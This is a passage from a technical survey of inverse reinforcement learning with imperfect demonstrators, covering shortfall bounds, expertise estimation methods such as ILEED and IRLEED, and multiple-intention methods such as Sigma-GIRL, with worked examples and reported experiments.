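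But weaker experts can provide at most the exact gaps, which a noisily rational expert with a known noise level already provides. These gaps leave r' in the feasible set, once 0.5 is added to its entries to bring them into the range from 0 to 1. With both gaps fixed at 0.5 and rewards in that range, V(R) − V(L) can still be anything from −0.33 to 1, so the observer can't tell where an agent will go after the buttons are exchanged.

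### The price in data

So far the observer has known every policy and transition probability. Poiani and colleagues also ask how many samples the observer needs to estimate them well enough. The observer can choose any state and action, and receives a sampled next state and one action from each expert in the chosen state. The estimated feasible set must be close to the true one, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, every reward in either set differs by at most ε in every entry from some reward in the other.

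Let S and A be the numbers of states and actions, ξ the largest of the bounds, and p the smallest non-zero probability with which any weaker expert takes an action. Up to constant factors, there are problems in which every algorithm needs at least

SA(S + log(1/δ)) / (ε²(1 − γ)²)

queries, and others, with q = ξ/p below 1, in which every algorithm needs at least

q² S log(1/δ) / (ε² p).

The first expression is the amount of data needed to learn from the best expert alone. Weaker experts therefore never make the estimation problem easier in the worst case.

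The second expression arises because the probabilities of rare actions are hard to estimate. If an expert visits a state once and takes a certain action there with probability p, the cap on that action's gap is q = ξ/p. With ξ = 0.005 and p = 0.01, the cap is 0.5, but an observer who estimates p as 0.012 gets a cap of 0.42. To keep the error in the cap below ε, the relative error in p must stay below about ε/q. That takes roughly q²/(ε²p) observations in each state, which is the second expression without the logarithm. If the weaker experts always make the same mistakes, p is 1 and the second expression is smaller than the first, so the extra queries are needed only for experts who make mistakes occasionally.

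Poiani and colleagues' algorithm queries every state and action the same number of times, counts the outcomes, and puts the estimated probabilities into the theorem. When ξ/p is at most 1 for every weaker expert, the number of queries it needs matches the larger of the two expressions up to constants and logarithms. The algorithm is then *minimax optimal*, meaning that no algorithm can guarantee substantially better results in the hardest cases. For larger ξ/p, Poiani and colleagues leave open a gap between the proven upper bound on the algorithm's queries and the lower bounds. The observer must also know p beforehand to choose the number of queries.

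Each query returns an action from every expert, so the number of queries understates the work if the observer has to collect each expert's demonstrations separately. That work grows in proportion to the number of experts. An observer who finds it too much can ignore the weaker experts and accept the larger feasible set.

The paper's one experiment uses a forest-management problem with 10 states, 2 actions and γ = 0.9. The weaker experts were the intermediate policies that a standard planning algorithm produced before reaching the optimal one. In many states, these experts lowered the cap on the gaps to well below the general limit of 10, and over 20 runs the estimated caps were almost identical to the exact ones. But Poiani and colleagues calculated ξ from the true reward, which an observer doing inverse reinforcement learning doesn't have.

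### Where a bound could come from

They do offer three ways to obtain ξ without knowing the reward. In the first, the weaker expert is optimal for slightly different transition probabilities, like a driver who is used to another car. The bound is 2γD/(1 − γ)², where D is the largest total difference between the two sets of probabilities for any state and action. With γ = 0.9, this is 180D. No shortfall can exceed 10, so the bound helps only if D is below about 0.056, which requires the two environments to be nearly identical.

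In the second, the weaker expert pursues the same reward with another discount factor γ', and the bound is 2|γ − γ'| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ')). With γ = 0.9 and γ' = 0.8 this is 10, which is too large to be useful. The formula adds two differences, but when rewards are never negative, one of them can't be positive, so half the bound is enough, which here is 5.

In the third and most natural case, the expert usually does what the best expert does. If the two experts' action probabilities, summed over actions, differ by at most ε in every state, Poiani and colleagues bound the shortfall by ε/(1 − γ). This bound can be too small. Suppose the best expert earns 1 on every step by staying in a good state, and another action earns 0 and leads to a state where every later reward is 0. With γ = 0.9, the best expert's return is 10. A weaker expert who takes the other action 5% of the time has a return of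 6.55, a shortfall of 3.45. The probabilities differ by 0.05 for each of the two actions, so ε is 0.1 and the formula gives a bound of 1.

The derivation counts the reward lost at the moment of the mistake but ignores that the two experts are in different states afterwards. A safe bound follows from the theorem. At most ε/2 of the weaker expert's choices in any state can be actions the best expert never takes, and each loses at most 1/(1 − γ) in reward, so the shortfall is at most ε/(2(1 − γ)²), which is 5 in the example. This bound is loose, and it exceeds the general limit when ε is above 2(1 − γ).

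If none of these cases applies, someone has to judge the shortfall directly, in units of an unspecified reward. A racing team can measure lap times, for example, but to convert them into reward it would have to know exactly how lap time trades off against tyre wear and risk. A team that knew this would have no need to infer the reward.

### When a premise is wrong

If ξ is too large, the observer learns less, but if it is too small, the theorem's feasible set excludes the true reward and nothing in the result reveals the mistake. For example, giving the expert who always presses 1 a bound of 0.4 instead of 1 forces ζ_L to be at most 0.2. The observer can't detect the mistake by finding an empty feasible set, because any set of upper bounds allows a constant reward, which is the same for every action in every state and gives every expert a shortfall of zero.

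The damage is limited. Multiplying the true reward by 0.4 reduces all the gaps and shortfalls by the same factor, so the scaled reward satisfies the bound of 0.4, and an agent trained on it behaves as it would under the true reward. As long as every bound is positive, some positive multiple of the true reward remains in the feasible set.

If the bounds are wrong by different factors, an observer who has to choose one reward can misjudge how serious one mistake is relative to another. Suppose the observer gives the expert who always presses 1 a bound of 0.1, and the expert who always presses 2 its correct bound of 0.67. This caps ζ_L at 0.05 and ζ_R at 0.5. An observer who favours wide margins will then choose a reward in which staying in L is a tenth as serious as leaving R, although the two mistakes are equally serious.

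A mistake about who is optimal does more harm. Suppose the expert assumed to be optimal always presses button 2. Every feasible reward must then make leaving R at least as good as staying there. This excludes the true reward and all its positive multiples, however loose the other bounds are. Poiani and colleagues' framework assumes that the best expert is optimal and has no way to check this, but even the best driver a team can hire may not be optimal.

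### Adding a ranking

A strict ranking excludes the constant reward, because it requires one demonstrator to do better than another. If the observer knows that the best expert does strictly better from L than the one who always presses 1, then ζ_L must be above zero. Together with the bound of 1, this gives 0 < ζ_L ≤ 0.5. The two kinds of evidence complement each other only slightly, because the true reward divided by a million still satisfies both.

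To find a lower limit above zero, the observer needs to know a minimum difference between policies. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) includes such differences as further linear constraints and shows that they add up along a chain. If A beats B by at least 0.2 and B beats C by at least 0.3, then A beats C by at least 0.5, so the best and worst possible policies differ by at least 0.5 under every reward that satisfies the constraints. Neither rankings nor minimum differences constrain the shaping term when the policies compared have the same distribution of starting states, for the reason given in the previous section.

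### Without an optimal expert

Kim and colleagues' main contribution is to remove the need for an optimal expert. They bound how far each demonstrator falls short of the best, find the set of rewards that satisfies each bound, and keep the rewards common to all the sets. The bounds apply to the average shortfall over starting states rather than to the shortfall in each state. They scale the rewards so that the entries in the reward table are non-negative and add up to 1.

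Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of feasible rewards. It shrinks the set exactly when the new demonstrator's shortfall exceeds their bound under some reward that was still feasible. One way to guarantee this is to find a demonstrator who does something new. Suppose the earlier demonstrators used N combinations of state and action in total, and the new one spends a share α of its discounted time on other combinations. A reward of 1/N for each old combination and zero for all others makes every earlier demonstrator optimal, but the new one falls short by α/N. Any bound below α/N rules this reward out.

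Upper bounds on shortfall can't replace the optimal expert, however, because it fixed the signs of the gaps, while the weaker experts only limited their size. Suppose we have only the two experts who always press 1 and always press 2, with their correct bounds of 1 and 0.67. A reward of 0.2 for each step in L and 0 for each step in R fits both bounds, since the largest shortfall it produces is 0.2 for the first expert and 0.13 for the second. An agent trained on this reward goes to L and stays there, which is the opposite of what it should do. The same problem arises whenever all the bounds are positive, because any reward fits them if it is scaled down enough.

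Kim and colleagues allow for this in their guarantees. They define the error as the most that the true best policy can lose under any feasible reward. Their first guarantee is that this error is at most the distance between the best policy's behaviour and some mixture of the demonstrators' behaviour, plus the average bound for that mixture. The guarantee is therefore useful only when the demonstrators are collectively close to optimal and the observer knows it.

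The second guarantee can hold even if no demonstrator is close to the best. It requires that, for every reward under which the best policy loses more than δ, some demonstrator exposes the error and has a bound within δ of their actual shortfall under some reward that makes the best policy optimal. Crude overestimates of the shortfall are safe in both papers, but they can make this guarantee unavailable. Even an error of zero would mean only that every remaining reward makes the best policy optimal, which the observer could have learned from one optimal expert.

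Kim and colleagues choose among the remaining rewards by picking the one that maximises the difference between the demonstrators' average return and that of a baseline policy known or assumed to be much worse. This excludes the constant reward whenever some feasible reward gives the demonstrators a higher average return than the baseline. The assumption about the baseline is in effect a ranking with two ranks, with the demonstrators above the baseline.

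They also prove that their approach can succeed where fitting a noisily rational model with preset noise levels fails. In the proof, one good demonstrator nearly always takes the right action, while many bad demonstrators take the wrong action. The bad demonstrators' bounds are too wide to affect the feasible set, but a method that maximises the likelihood of all the data follows them because there are more of them. A similar example against ranking methods is less convincing, because it compares everyone with the worst demonstrator and omits the comparison between the best and the middling ones.

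Poiani and colleagues left large problems and fixed sets of recorded demonstrations to future work. Kim and colleagues provide an algorithm for both, which trains neural networks for the reward and the value function and penalises violations of the constraints. They tested the exact version of their method in a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals that serve as shortcuts. When each demonstrator knew a single portal, going from one demonstrator to 20 reduced the best policy's loss under the learned reward from 0.389 to 0.043, compared with 0.564 to 0.550 for a noisily rational model. When each added demonstrator knew more portals than the one before, and the last knew all of them, the loss fell from 0.428 to 0.002 with their method and from 0.594 to 0.330 with the noisily rational model. The noisily rational model assumed the same noise level for every demonstrator, which is a handicap when one knows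 one portal and another knows 20.

The neural version trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on five demonstrators who could each use only one of five arithmetic tools. The learned scores were higher for the correct answer than for a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The noisily rational model averaged 32%, worse than the 50% of a constant reward. These results are encouraging, but the researchers designed the demonstrators' weaknesses themselves, and each tool or portal had a demonstrator who knew it.

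In the grid, Kim and colleagues set every bound to 0.1. If the shortfalls are unknown, they suggest tuning the bounds, starting with loose ones and tightening them while watching the penalties and the performance on validation data. We can't tell from the penalties alone that a bound has become too tight, because the constant reward satisfies every bound. The choice of bounds then depends on the validation data, so someone must be able to recognise good behaviour there.

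## Experts whose skill must be estimated from the data

The bounds in the previous section have to come from someone who can judge the demonstrators. Without such a judge, an observer who knows who made each recording can try to estimate everyone's skill from the recordings. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a large collection of chess games. The observer doesn't know how good the players are, but knows who played each game and can look for players whose moves deserve more weight.

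### Mistakes as random choices

Their method, ILEED, learns a policy and not a reward. It assumes that there is one optimal policy π\* for everyone. In state s, demonstrator i follows π\* with probability ρᵢ(s) and otherwise picks one of the |A| actions at random, so

πᵢ(a|s) = ρᵢ(s) π\*(a|s) + (1 − ρᵢ(s)) / |A|.

The number ρᵢ(s) is the demonstrator's expertise in that state. ILEED computes it from two lists of numbers, one describing which skills the state requires and the other how good the demonstrator is at each. It multiplies the lists entry by entry, adds up the products and maps the sum to a number between 0 and 1. The same person can therefore be good at washing dishes and bad at vacuuming. Training adjusts the policy and both lists to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. If every expertise value is 1, the method is the same as ordinary behavioural cloning.

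Different policies can fit the recordings equally well. Suppose two people in the two rooms press the right button 70% and 60% of the time. If the optimal policy always presses the right button, expertise levels of 0.4 and 0.2 fit these rates. If it presses the right button only 80% of the time, levels of 0.67 and 0.33 also fit. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the optimal policy is unique if the observer knows the skill list of every state and these lists depend on each other in a suitable way. Raising a demonstrator's expertise in one state then changes it in others, where the new levels don't fit the recordings.

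The proof does not cover demonstrators who have the same expertise in all states, the version Beliaev and colleagues used in three of their four experiments. There, expertise can rise in every state at once, as in the example. This does little harm, because an agent that always takes the most probable action behaves the same way under both policies.

In one simulated test, ten demonstrators moved through a grid with obstacles. One followed a trained policy 99% of the time, and the other nine followed it 1% of the time. ILEED earned an average reward of 0.91, compared with 0.18 for behavioural cloning. In another test, each of three demonstrators was an expert at one task and nearly random at the other two. ILEED scored 0.70, while the best demonstrator scored 0.44.

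The gains on human data were smaller. Six people controlled a robot arm that had to place a square nut on a rod. Over seven combinations of their recordings, ILEED succeeded 66.4% of the time on average, compared with 61.6% for behavioural cloning with memory. On the full set of recordings, both succeeded 78% of the time. In chess endgames, the estimated expertise of five groups of players rose with their ratings, but only from 0.921 to 0.933.

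The simulated mistakes were uniformly random, as ILEED assumes. *Imitating the Imperfect* criticises this assumption for leaving out mistakes that follow a pattern. The assumption also makes harmful and harmless mistakes equally likely, so mistakes, like the noise that D-REX adds to a copied expert, carry no information about the reward.

### One reward and two noise levels

A noisily rational expert makes worse mistakes less often, so the frequency of each mistake reveals how much worse that action is than the best one. The theorem of Cao and colleagues shows how much more an observer can learn by adding a second such expert with a different noise level.

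Suppose the experts share the reward r, the transition probabilities and γ, but have noise levels λ₁ and λ₂, policies π₁ and π₂, and value functions v₁ and v₂. Let T_a be the matrix of transition probabilities after action a, and I the identity matrix. The theorem applies to each expert separately, so for every action a,

r(·,a) = λ₁ log π₁(a|·) + (I − γT_a)v₁ = λ₂ log π₂(a|·) + (I − γT_a)v₂.

Rearranging gives

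(I − γT_a)(v₁ − v₂) = λ₂ log π₂(a|·) − λ₁ log π₁(a|·).

An observer who knows both noise levels knows everything on the right-hand side. The matrix I − γT_a is invertible because γ is below 1, so the equations for a single action are enough to determine v₁ − v₂.

The equations for the other actions must give the same v₁ − v₂. This determines the ratio λ₁/λ₂, even when the observer knows neither noise level, unless both experts choose uniformly at random. If two different ratios satisfied all the equations, subtracting one set of equations from the other would show that log π₁ is a shaping term. The reward would then be a shaping term too, so every policy would be equally good and both experts would choose uniformly at random.

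In the two rooms, an expert with λ₁ = 0.5 presses the right button 73% of the time, and one with λ₂ = 1 does so 62% of the time. With these noise levels, the right-hand side is −0.317 for both buttons in both rooms, so v₁ − v₂ is about −0.635 in each room. An observer who assumed both noise levels were 0.5 would get −0.08 for the right button and 0.17 for the wrong one, and no v₁ − v₂ would satisfy all four equations.

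However, r' produces the same 73% and 62%. The equations contain only the difference between v₁ and v₂, so we can add any function of the state to both. This adds a shaping term to the reward and leaves both policies unchanged. Each state still has one free number, and we know no more about d = v(R) − v(L) than we did with one expert.

The second expert provides no information about the reward that the first did not. Every reward that fits π₁ predicts the same π₂ for a given ratio of noise levels, so the observer could calculate π₂ without watching the second expert. A second expert can still make the gaps easier to measure. At a noise level of 0.05, an expert presses the wrong button about once in 22,000 times, whereas a noisier expert does so often enough for the observer to count the errors. If the second expert worked in a different environment, v₁ and v₂ would be multiplied by different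 matrices and would no longer appear only as a difference, so the second expert could provide new information about the reward.

### Noise or strength of preference

We can't work out the noise levels themselves from their ratio. If we multiply the reward, the value function and the noise level by the same positive number, the formula in the theorem still holds with the same policy. Suppose one person gets a reward of 1 for each step in R and has a noise level of 0.25, while another gets 2 and has a noise level of 0.5. Both press the right button 88% of the time. A person who cares twice as much behaves the same as one who is half as noisy, and changing the environment doesn't help, because the scaling doesn't change behaviour there either.

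Even the ratio assumes that both experts care equally strongly. The expert who presses the right button 62% of the time may be twice as noisy as the one who presses it 73% of the time, or may be just as careful but care half as much about being in R. An estimate of skill from behaviour alone therefore measures how strong a person's preferences are relative to their noise.

This confusion is harmless when training an agent, but it matters when someone uses the estimates to decide whom to trust. An excellent driver could get a low skill estimate from a practice session in which they had nothing at stake.

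Some observers can set the noise levels based on how they collect the data. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses an initial set of demonstrations and a second set in which the person is asked to attend to particular features. It assumes the same reward for both sets, but gives the second set high reliability for those features and low reliability for the rest. These values are assumptions about the person's attention, not estimates from the recordings.

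### A bias for each demonstrator

People can also be wrong about what is worth pursuing. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, model this as well as noise. In their method, IRLEED, the shared reward is θ·f(s,a), a weighted sum of features. Demonstrator i acts on a perceived reward (θ + εᵢ)·f(s,a), where εᵢ is a personal bias, and chooses actions with probability

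πᵢ(a|s) ∝ exp(βᵢ Qᵢ(s,a)).

Here Qᵢ is the value of the action under the perceived reward, including the entropy bonus. The precision βᵢ is the reciprocal of the noise level.

The likelihood is the probability of all the recordings given θ and everyone's bias and precision. The transition probabilities contribute factors that do not depend on these parameters, so maximising the likelihood means maximising the sum of log πᵢ(a|s) over all recorded actions. For each demonstrator, IRLEED computes the policy that the current parameters predict and the feature expectations of that policy. It subtracts these from the observed feature expectations to get a difference Dᵢ, and then moves the parameters in the following directions:

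| Parameter | Direction | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward θ | Σ βᵢDᵢ | Raises the weight of features that demonstrators collect more than predicted, with more influence for precise demonstrators |
| Bias εᵢ | βᵢDᵢ | Does the same for one demonstrator's perceived reward |
| Precision βᵢ | (θ + εᵢ)·Dᵢ | Rises if the demonstrator collects more perceived reward than predicted |

It repeats these steps until the parameters converge. If all biases are fixed at zero and all precisions at 1, the method updates only θ and becomes standard maximum-entropy IRL on the pooled recordings. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that when all demonstrators provide the same number of recordings, the pooled method's policy has a return under the true reward equal to the demonstrators' average. Estimating biases and precisions is meant to produce a policy with a higher return than this average.

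The difficulty is that the likelihood depends only on the products βᵢ(θ + εᵢ). Suppose the only feature is being in R, and two people press the right button 65% and 80% of the time. Their products are then 1.2 and 2.8, and all of these explanations fit equally well:

| Explanation | θ | Biases | Precisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are equally precise, and their biases are opposite | 1 | −0.4 and 0.4 | 2 and 2 |
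| Neither is biased, and one is more precise | 1 | 0 and 0 | 1.2 and 2.8 |
| L is the better room, and both are badly mistaken | −1 | 1.6 and 2.4 | 2 and 2 |

Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the true θ maximises the likelihood, but note that other values do too, so they cannot guarantee recovering it. In fact, if the biases are unrestricted, every θ reaches the same maximum, because the biases can compensate for any change in θ. Beliaev and Pedarsani warn that the likelihood does not rule out a shared reward of zero with a completely different bias for each demonstrator.

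### What separates bias from noise

With several features, the recordings contain some evidence of bias. A change in precision multiplies all of a person's weights by the same factor, but a bias can change their proportions. If one driver gives lap time twice as much weight as tyre wear and another weighs them equally, a difference in precision can't explain the mismatch. At least one of the drivers must be biased, but the recordings don't show which.

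IRLEED needs a further assumption to choose between them. The version with neural networks penalises the squares of the biases, which Beliaev and Pedarsani describe as assuming that each person's reward varies slightly from the common one. If we knew the precisions, the recordings would determine each person's perceived reward, at least within a family of rewards that excludes shaping. The shared reward with the smallest sum of squared biases would then be the average of the perceived rewards. The penalty therefore favours explanations in which the biases average to zero. This holds only approximately in training, which balances the penalty against the fit to the data.

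The penalty does not solve the scale problem. Halving the shared reward and all biases while doubling the precisions leaves every policy unchanged but cuts the penalty to a quarter. With no other restriction, the optimisation would keep shrinking the rewards, so the final scale depends on the precisions' starting values and how quickly they change.

In the grid experiments, the order of the updates has an effect similar to the penalty's. Beliaev and Pedarsani update θ until it converges, and only then update the biases and precisions. At convergence, the terms βᵢDᵢ sum to zero. The first updates to the biases are proportional to these terms, so they also sum to zero.

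### How well IRLEED performs

The grid experiments used five simulated demonstrators at a time, with 40 recordings from each. Beliaev and Pedarsani drew the biases from a normal distribution with mean zero and tested 121 combinations of bias and precision, each with 100 random seeds. The policies from IRLEED performed 30.3% better on average than those from maximum-entropy IRL on the pooled data, and the advantage was greatest when demonstrators were precise but biased. In one example, the demonstrators visited the top left corner too often, so maximum-entropy IRL gave that corner too high a reward, and IRLEED corrected this.

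For larger problems, Beliaev and Pedarsani built IRLEED on inverse soft-Q learning (IQ), which learns a single network for action values instead of separate ones for the reward and the policy. They added the biases to the action values. They next tested it on two standard control tasks, balancing a pole (Cartpole) and landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander), with three demonstrators each. The table gives average returns in Lunar Lander for methods that learned only from recordings, as a fraction of the best demonstrator's return.

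| Demonstrators | ILEED | IQ | IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy and biased | 0.84 | 0.81 | 1.34 |
| Noisy only | 1.06 | 1.05 | 1.18 |
| Biased only | 0.85 | 0.99 | 1.14 |
| Neither | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

ILEED, whose model does not include bias, did worse than the best demonstrator whenever the demonstrators were biased. In Cartpole, IRLEED scored 1.56 with noisy and biased demonstrators, against 1.38 for ILEED and 0.96 for IQ, but IRLEED and ILEED tied at 1.05 when the demonstrators were biased but not noisy. Each demonstrator's bias came from a separate randomly initialised network, so there was no reason to expect the biases to be in the same direction.

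An Atari test combined recordings of a trained agent with recordings of people. IRLEED scored 910 in Space Invaders and 9,336 in Q\*bert, compared with 755 and 8,182 for IQ. The people played better than the agent, averaging 1,801 and 17,340 compared with its 1,285 and 14,760, but their recordings were hard to use because they came from screenshots of web browsers, with different colours and timing. The test therefore shows that IRLEED can learn from mismatched sources, but not that it can estimate skill.

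In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the three demonstrators had returns of 3,457, 2,121 and 216. IRLEED outperformed IQ on the mixture of their recordings, but did worse than when it learned from the best demonstrator alone, so an observer who knew which demonstrator was best would have done better to discard the other recordings.

Only the grid experiments examined the recovered reward. In the other tests, a good policy is only weak evidence that the reward would still work in a changed environment. Kim and colleagues argue that, even with methods of this type, it remains an open question whether suboptimal demonstrations alone are enough to provably recover a reward that makes the best policy optimal. They didn't test IRLEED in their own comparison, which used fixed noise levels.

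### When most demonstrators make the same mistake

Averaging across demonstrators reduces the effect of their biases when those biases are independent and centred on zero. If each bias has a standard deviation of 0.5, the average has a standard deviation of 0.22 with five demonstrators and 0.05 with a hundred. Adding demonstrators does not reduce a mistake that they all make.

Suppose R is worth 1 more than L, but four of five equally precise people believe it is worth 1 less. The average of their perceived rewards is −0.6, so the shared reward that minimises the squared biases favours L. The four mistaken people then appear to have a bias of −0.4, and the one who is right appears to have a bias of 1.6. Estimating precision does not prevent this error, because people who make the same mistake consistently look precise, and the update for θ gives precise demonstrators more influence.

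ILEED has the same problem. If four people press the wrong button 90% of the time and the fifth presses the right button 90% of the time, with equally many recordings from each, the most likely optimal policy is to press the wrong button. ILEED then gives the four an expertise of 0.8 and the fifth close to zero.

The method in *Imitating the Imperfect* allows for systematic mistakes. It models each person's recordings as a mixture of two policies that everyone shares, one optimal and one suboptimal, with a share αᵢ from the optimal one. It then trains a classifier to predict who made each choice, and uses the predictions to estimate both the shares and which choices are optimal. But swapping the two policies and replacing every αᵢ with 1 − αᵢ leaves the recordings equally probable. This is a simple case of the general result that behaviour alone cannot distinguish mistakes from aims. The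 method therefore also uses an expert's judgements of a few choices, and *Imitating the Imperfect* reports that one judgement is enough to settle which policy is which.

One judgement can be enough in that model because only two policies need to be labelled. In IRLEED, demonstrators can share a separate bias in the weight of every feature, so an expert would have to provide information about each weight they all misjudge.

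## Experts who pursue different rewards

IRLEED assumes that all demonstrators share one reward and treats the differences between them as errors. When one person likes L and another likes R, the average of their rewards describes neither person. Multiple-intention IRL therefore infers several rewards at once. *Truly Batch Model-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning about Multiple Intentions* (Ramponi, Likmeta and colleagues, 2020) defines the problem for m experts and k rewards, with k no larger than m. Each expert optimises one of the rewards, and the observer has to infer both the rewards and which one each expert optimises.

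In this version, the observer knows k and who made each recording. *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011), the earliest formulation, lets one person have different aims at different times, such as driving safely to the shop one day and rushing to a meeting the next. The observer therefore has to sort each recording separately.

### Grouping by intention or by behaviour

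Two people with the same reward may behave differently, for example by taking different but equally short routes to work. Ramponi and colleagues therefore distinguish grouping experts by intention from grouping them by behaviour. Grouping by intention lets the observer use the recordings of both commuters to learn the reward they share.

But the observer must first restrict which rewards are possible. Every policy is optimal under the reward that is zero everywhere, so without a restriction all experts could belong to a single group. Conversely, experts who pursue different rewards can behave identically, and an observer who sees them in only one environment cannot tell them apart. In the two-room example, a person who pursues r and a person who pursues r' press the same buttons, although they would behave differently if someone swapped the buttons.

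If experts are noisily rational with equal noise levels, the two kinds of grouping produce the same groups. Each reward then has only one noisily rational policy, so experts who behave differently must have different rewards.

### Sorting and explaining in turn

An observer who knew the groups could run ordinary IRL on each one, and an observer who knew the rewards could sort the recordings. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues alternate between the two tasks with expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard method for fitting models with missing labels. It starts with K random rewards and a guess ρⱼ at the share of recordings that belongs to each. The first step computes the probability that recording i belongs to group j:

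zᵢⱼ ∝ ρⱼ Π πⱼ(a|s).

The product runs over all the choices in the recording, and πⱼ is the noisily rational policy for reward j. The second step sets each ρⱼ to the average of zᵢⱼ over the recordings. It then adjusts reward j to make the recordings as probable as possible, weighting recording i by zᵢⱼ. The two steps repeat for a set number of rounds.

Suppose the current guesses in the two-room example are that half the recordings come from people who earn 1 per step in R and half from people who earn 1 per step in L, all with a noise level of 0.5. Each press that heads for R (button 2 in L or button 1 in R) is 2.7 times as probable for the first group as for the second. After one such press, the probability that the recording comes from the first group is 73%, and after three it is 95%.

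Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tested the method on 12 recordings from a 5 by 5 grid with puddles. One expert avoided the puddles on the way to a goal, and the other ignored them. With K set to 5, EM found two distinct policies and three copies. It assigned the clear recordings to the right expert and divided the ambiguous ones between groups. For instance, after the first round, one path from the expert who ignored puddles had a 30% probability of belonging to the other expert.

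In a second test, one person acted out four driving styles in a simulator, including a "student", who avoided collisions but did not mind leaving the road, and a "demolition" driver, who hit every car. The researchers then gave the algorithms a new recording of the student. An agent that used the groups scored higher under the student's reward than one that learned from the new recording alone or one that pooled all the recordings. But the four styles were deliberately different, which makes them easier to sort than those of four ordinary drivers.

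### Weights that make the gradient vanish

This form of EM needs the transition probabilities and has to solve the decision problem again whenever a reward changes. Ramponi and colleagues' method, Σ-GIRL, needs only the recordings. Like RankIRL, it assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of q known features, so a policy with feature expectations μ has a return of w·μ. The weights w are nonnegative and add up to 1.

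Suppose the policy has d adjustable parameters, and let J be the matrix that gives the rate at which each feature expectation changes with each parameter. The return then changes at the rates Jw, which is the *policy gradient*. If the expert's policy is optimal and small changes in every direction are possible, none of them can raise the return, so

Jw = 0.

A racing driver might have one parameter, how late to brake, and two features, lap time and tyre wear. If braking slightly later improves the lap-time feature at a rate of 2 and worsens the tyre feature at a rate of 3, the weights must satisfy 2w₁ − 3w₂ = 0. Since the weights add up to 1, w₁ is 0.6 and w₂ is 0.4. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the gradient is also zero at the worst possible braking point.

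The observer has to estimate J. Σ-GIRL first fits a policy to the recordings by behavioural cloning. It then estimates J without a model of the environment, by combining the features collected in each recording with the gradients of the log-probabilities of the actions that preceded them.

Errors in the estimate Ĵ usually mean that no weights make the gradient exactly zero. An earlier method, GIRL, chooses the weights with the smallest gradient. Σ-GIRL also considers how uncertain each entry of Ĵ is. Because Ĵ is an average over n recordings, its errors are approximately Gaussian, with a covariance of Σ/n. Σ-GIRL looks for the weights w and the corrected matrix M that make Ĵ most probable, subject to Mw = 0. For any given w, the best M has a closed form, and the problem reduces to minimising

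(Ĵw)ᵀ C⁻¹ (Ĵw),

where C is the covariance that Σ implies for the gradient Ĵw. Thus a large gradient counts against a set of weights only if it is large compared with its sampling error.

The same calculation gives a likelihood p(Dᵢ|w) for all the recordings Dᵢ of expert i, which Ramponi and colleagues use in EM. With αⱼ as the share of experts who pursue reward j, the probability that expert i pursues it is

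zᵢⱼ = αⱼ p(Dᵢ|wⱼ) / Σₕ αₕ p(Dᵢ|wₕ).

Each wⱼ then minimises a weighted sum of the expression above over all experts, where expert i's weight is zᵢⱼ times their number of recordings. An expert whose aims are unclear contributes a little to several rewards.

### What the error bound assumes

For a single expert, Ramponi and colleagues prove that the average distance between the estimated and true weights is at most

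√(16 d q ‖Σ‖ / (s² n)).

Here ‖Σ‖ is the largest variance of the estimate in any direction, and s is the smallest non-zero singular value of J. A small s means that some other weights also make the gradient nearly zero. Quadrupling the number of recordings halves the bound.

The theorem assumes that Σ is the true covariance and that Ĵ is unbiased, so it does not cover errors from the behavioural cloning step. It also assumes that only one set of weights makes the gradient vanish. If the racing driver also cared about fuel but still had only one parameter, there would be one equation for three weights, and many combinations would fit.

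More parameters do not help if some combination of the features is a shaping term. Shaping adds the same amount to every policy's return, so its rate of change is zero. If all the true weights are positive, the observer can add a little of that combination to them, rescale, and get other weights that fit equally well. The bound assumes unique weights, so it holds only if someone has already chosen features that cannot be combined into a shaping term.

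In a continuous grid world where one expert had to reach a goal and avoid the border, Σ-GIRL recovered almost exactly the right weights from 30 recordings. To test the grouping, Ramponi and colleagues used a world with puddles. One agent ignored the puddles, while three others avoided them by going up, going down or choosing at random between the two. With k set to 2, Σ-GIRL grouped the agents more accurately than Babeş-Vroman and colleagues' method, and took 1.2 to 1.5 seconds, compared with 61 to 93 seconds for the other method. Σ-GIRL could not recover the weights of the agent that always went up from that agent's recordings alone, but it could when the recordings of the agent that went down were added.

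### Twitter users, drivers and a dam

Ramponi and colleagues also asked why people retweet. They collected 468,304 tweets from the 5,745 accounts that 14 users followed between November 2018 and January 2019. Nobody knew which tweets the users had seen, so the researchers assumed that each user saw any given tweet with a probability of 1%. With k set to 3, Σ-GIRL found these weights:

| Group | Users | Popularity of retweeted posts | Number of recent retweets | Time since last retweet |
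|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.19 |

The algorithm had no information about the type of account, but group 3 consisted of a bot, a company and two recruiters, which is some evidence that the groups are real. The interpretation of the weights is less convincing. The time feature, as Ramponi and colleagues define it, increases with the gap between retweets, so a positive weight should favour waiting in both groups 1 and 2. Yet they describe group 1 as wanting to retweet popular posts often and group 2 as not wanting to retweet too often.

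In 2021, some of the same researchers applied Σ-GIRL to driving data from ten people, who each drove 50 stretches of 40 seconds in a highway simulator. The features penalised staying left when the right lane was free, changing lanes, and being close to the car in front. When set to find four groups, the method put together three drivers who kept right except to overtake, and another five who mostly stayed out of the right lane to maintain their speed. It put each of the other two drivers in a group alone. These two may have had unusual aims, but a consistent bad habit would look the same.

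Grouping the drivers by their feature expectations instead put the three drivers who kept right together with two who preferred speed, and separated one of the fast drivers from others who seemed to have the same aims. Nobody knew the drivers' true rewards, so the comparison doesn't establish which grouping is right. As a partial check, the researchers trained an agent on each learned reward. The agent generally scored higher under that reward than the human drivers did, but for one of the four groups the training failed to find a good policy.

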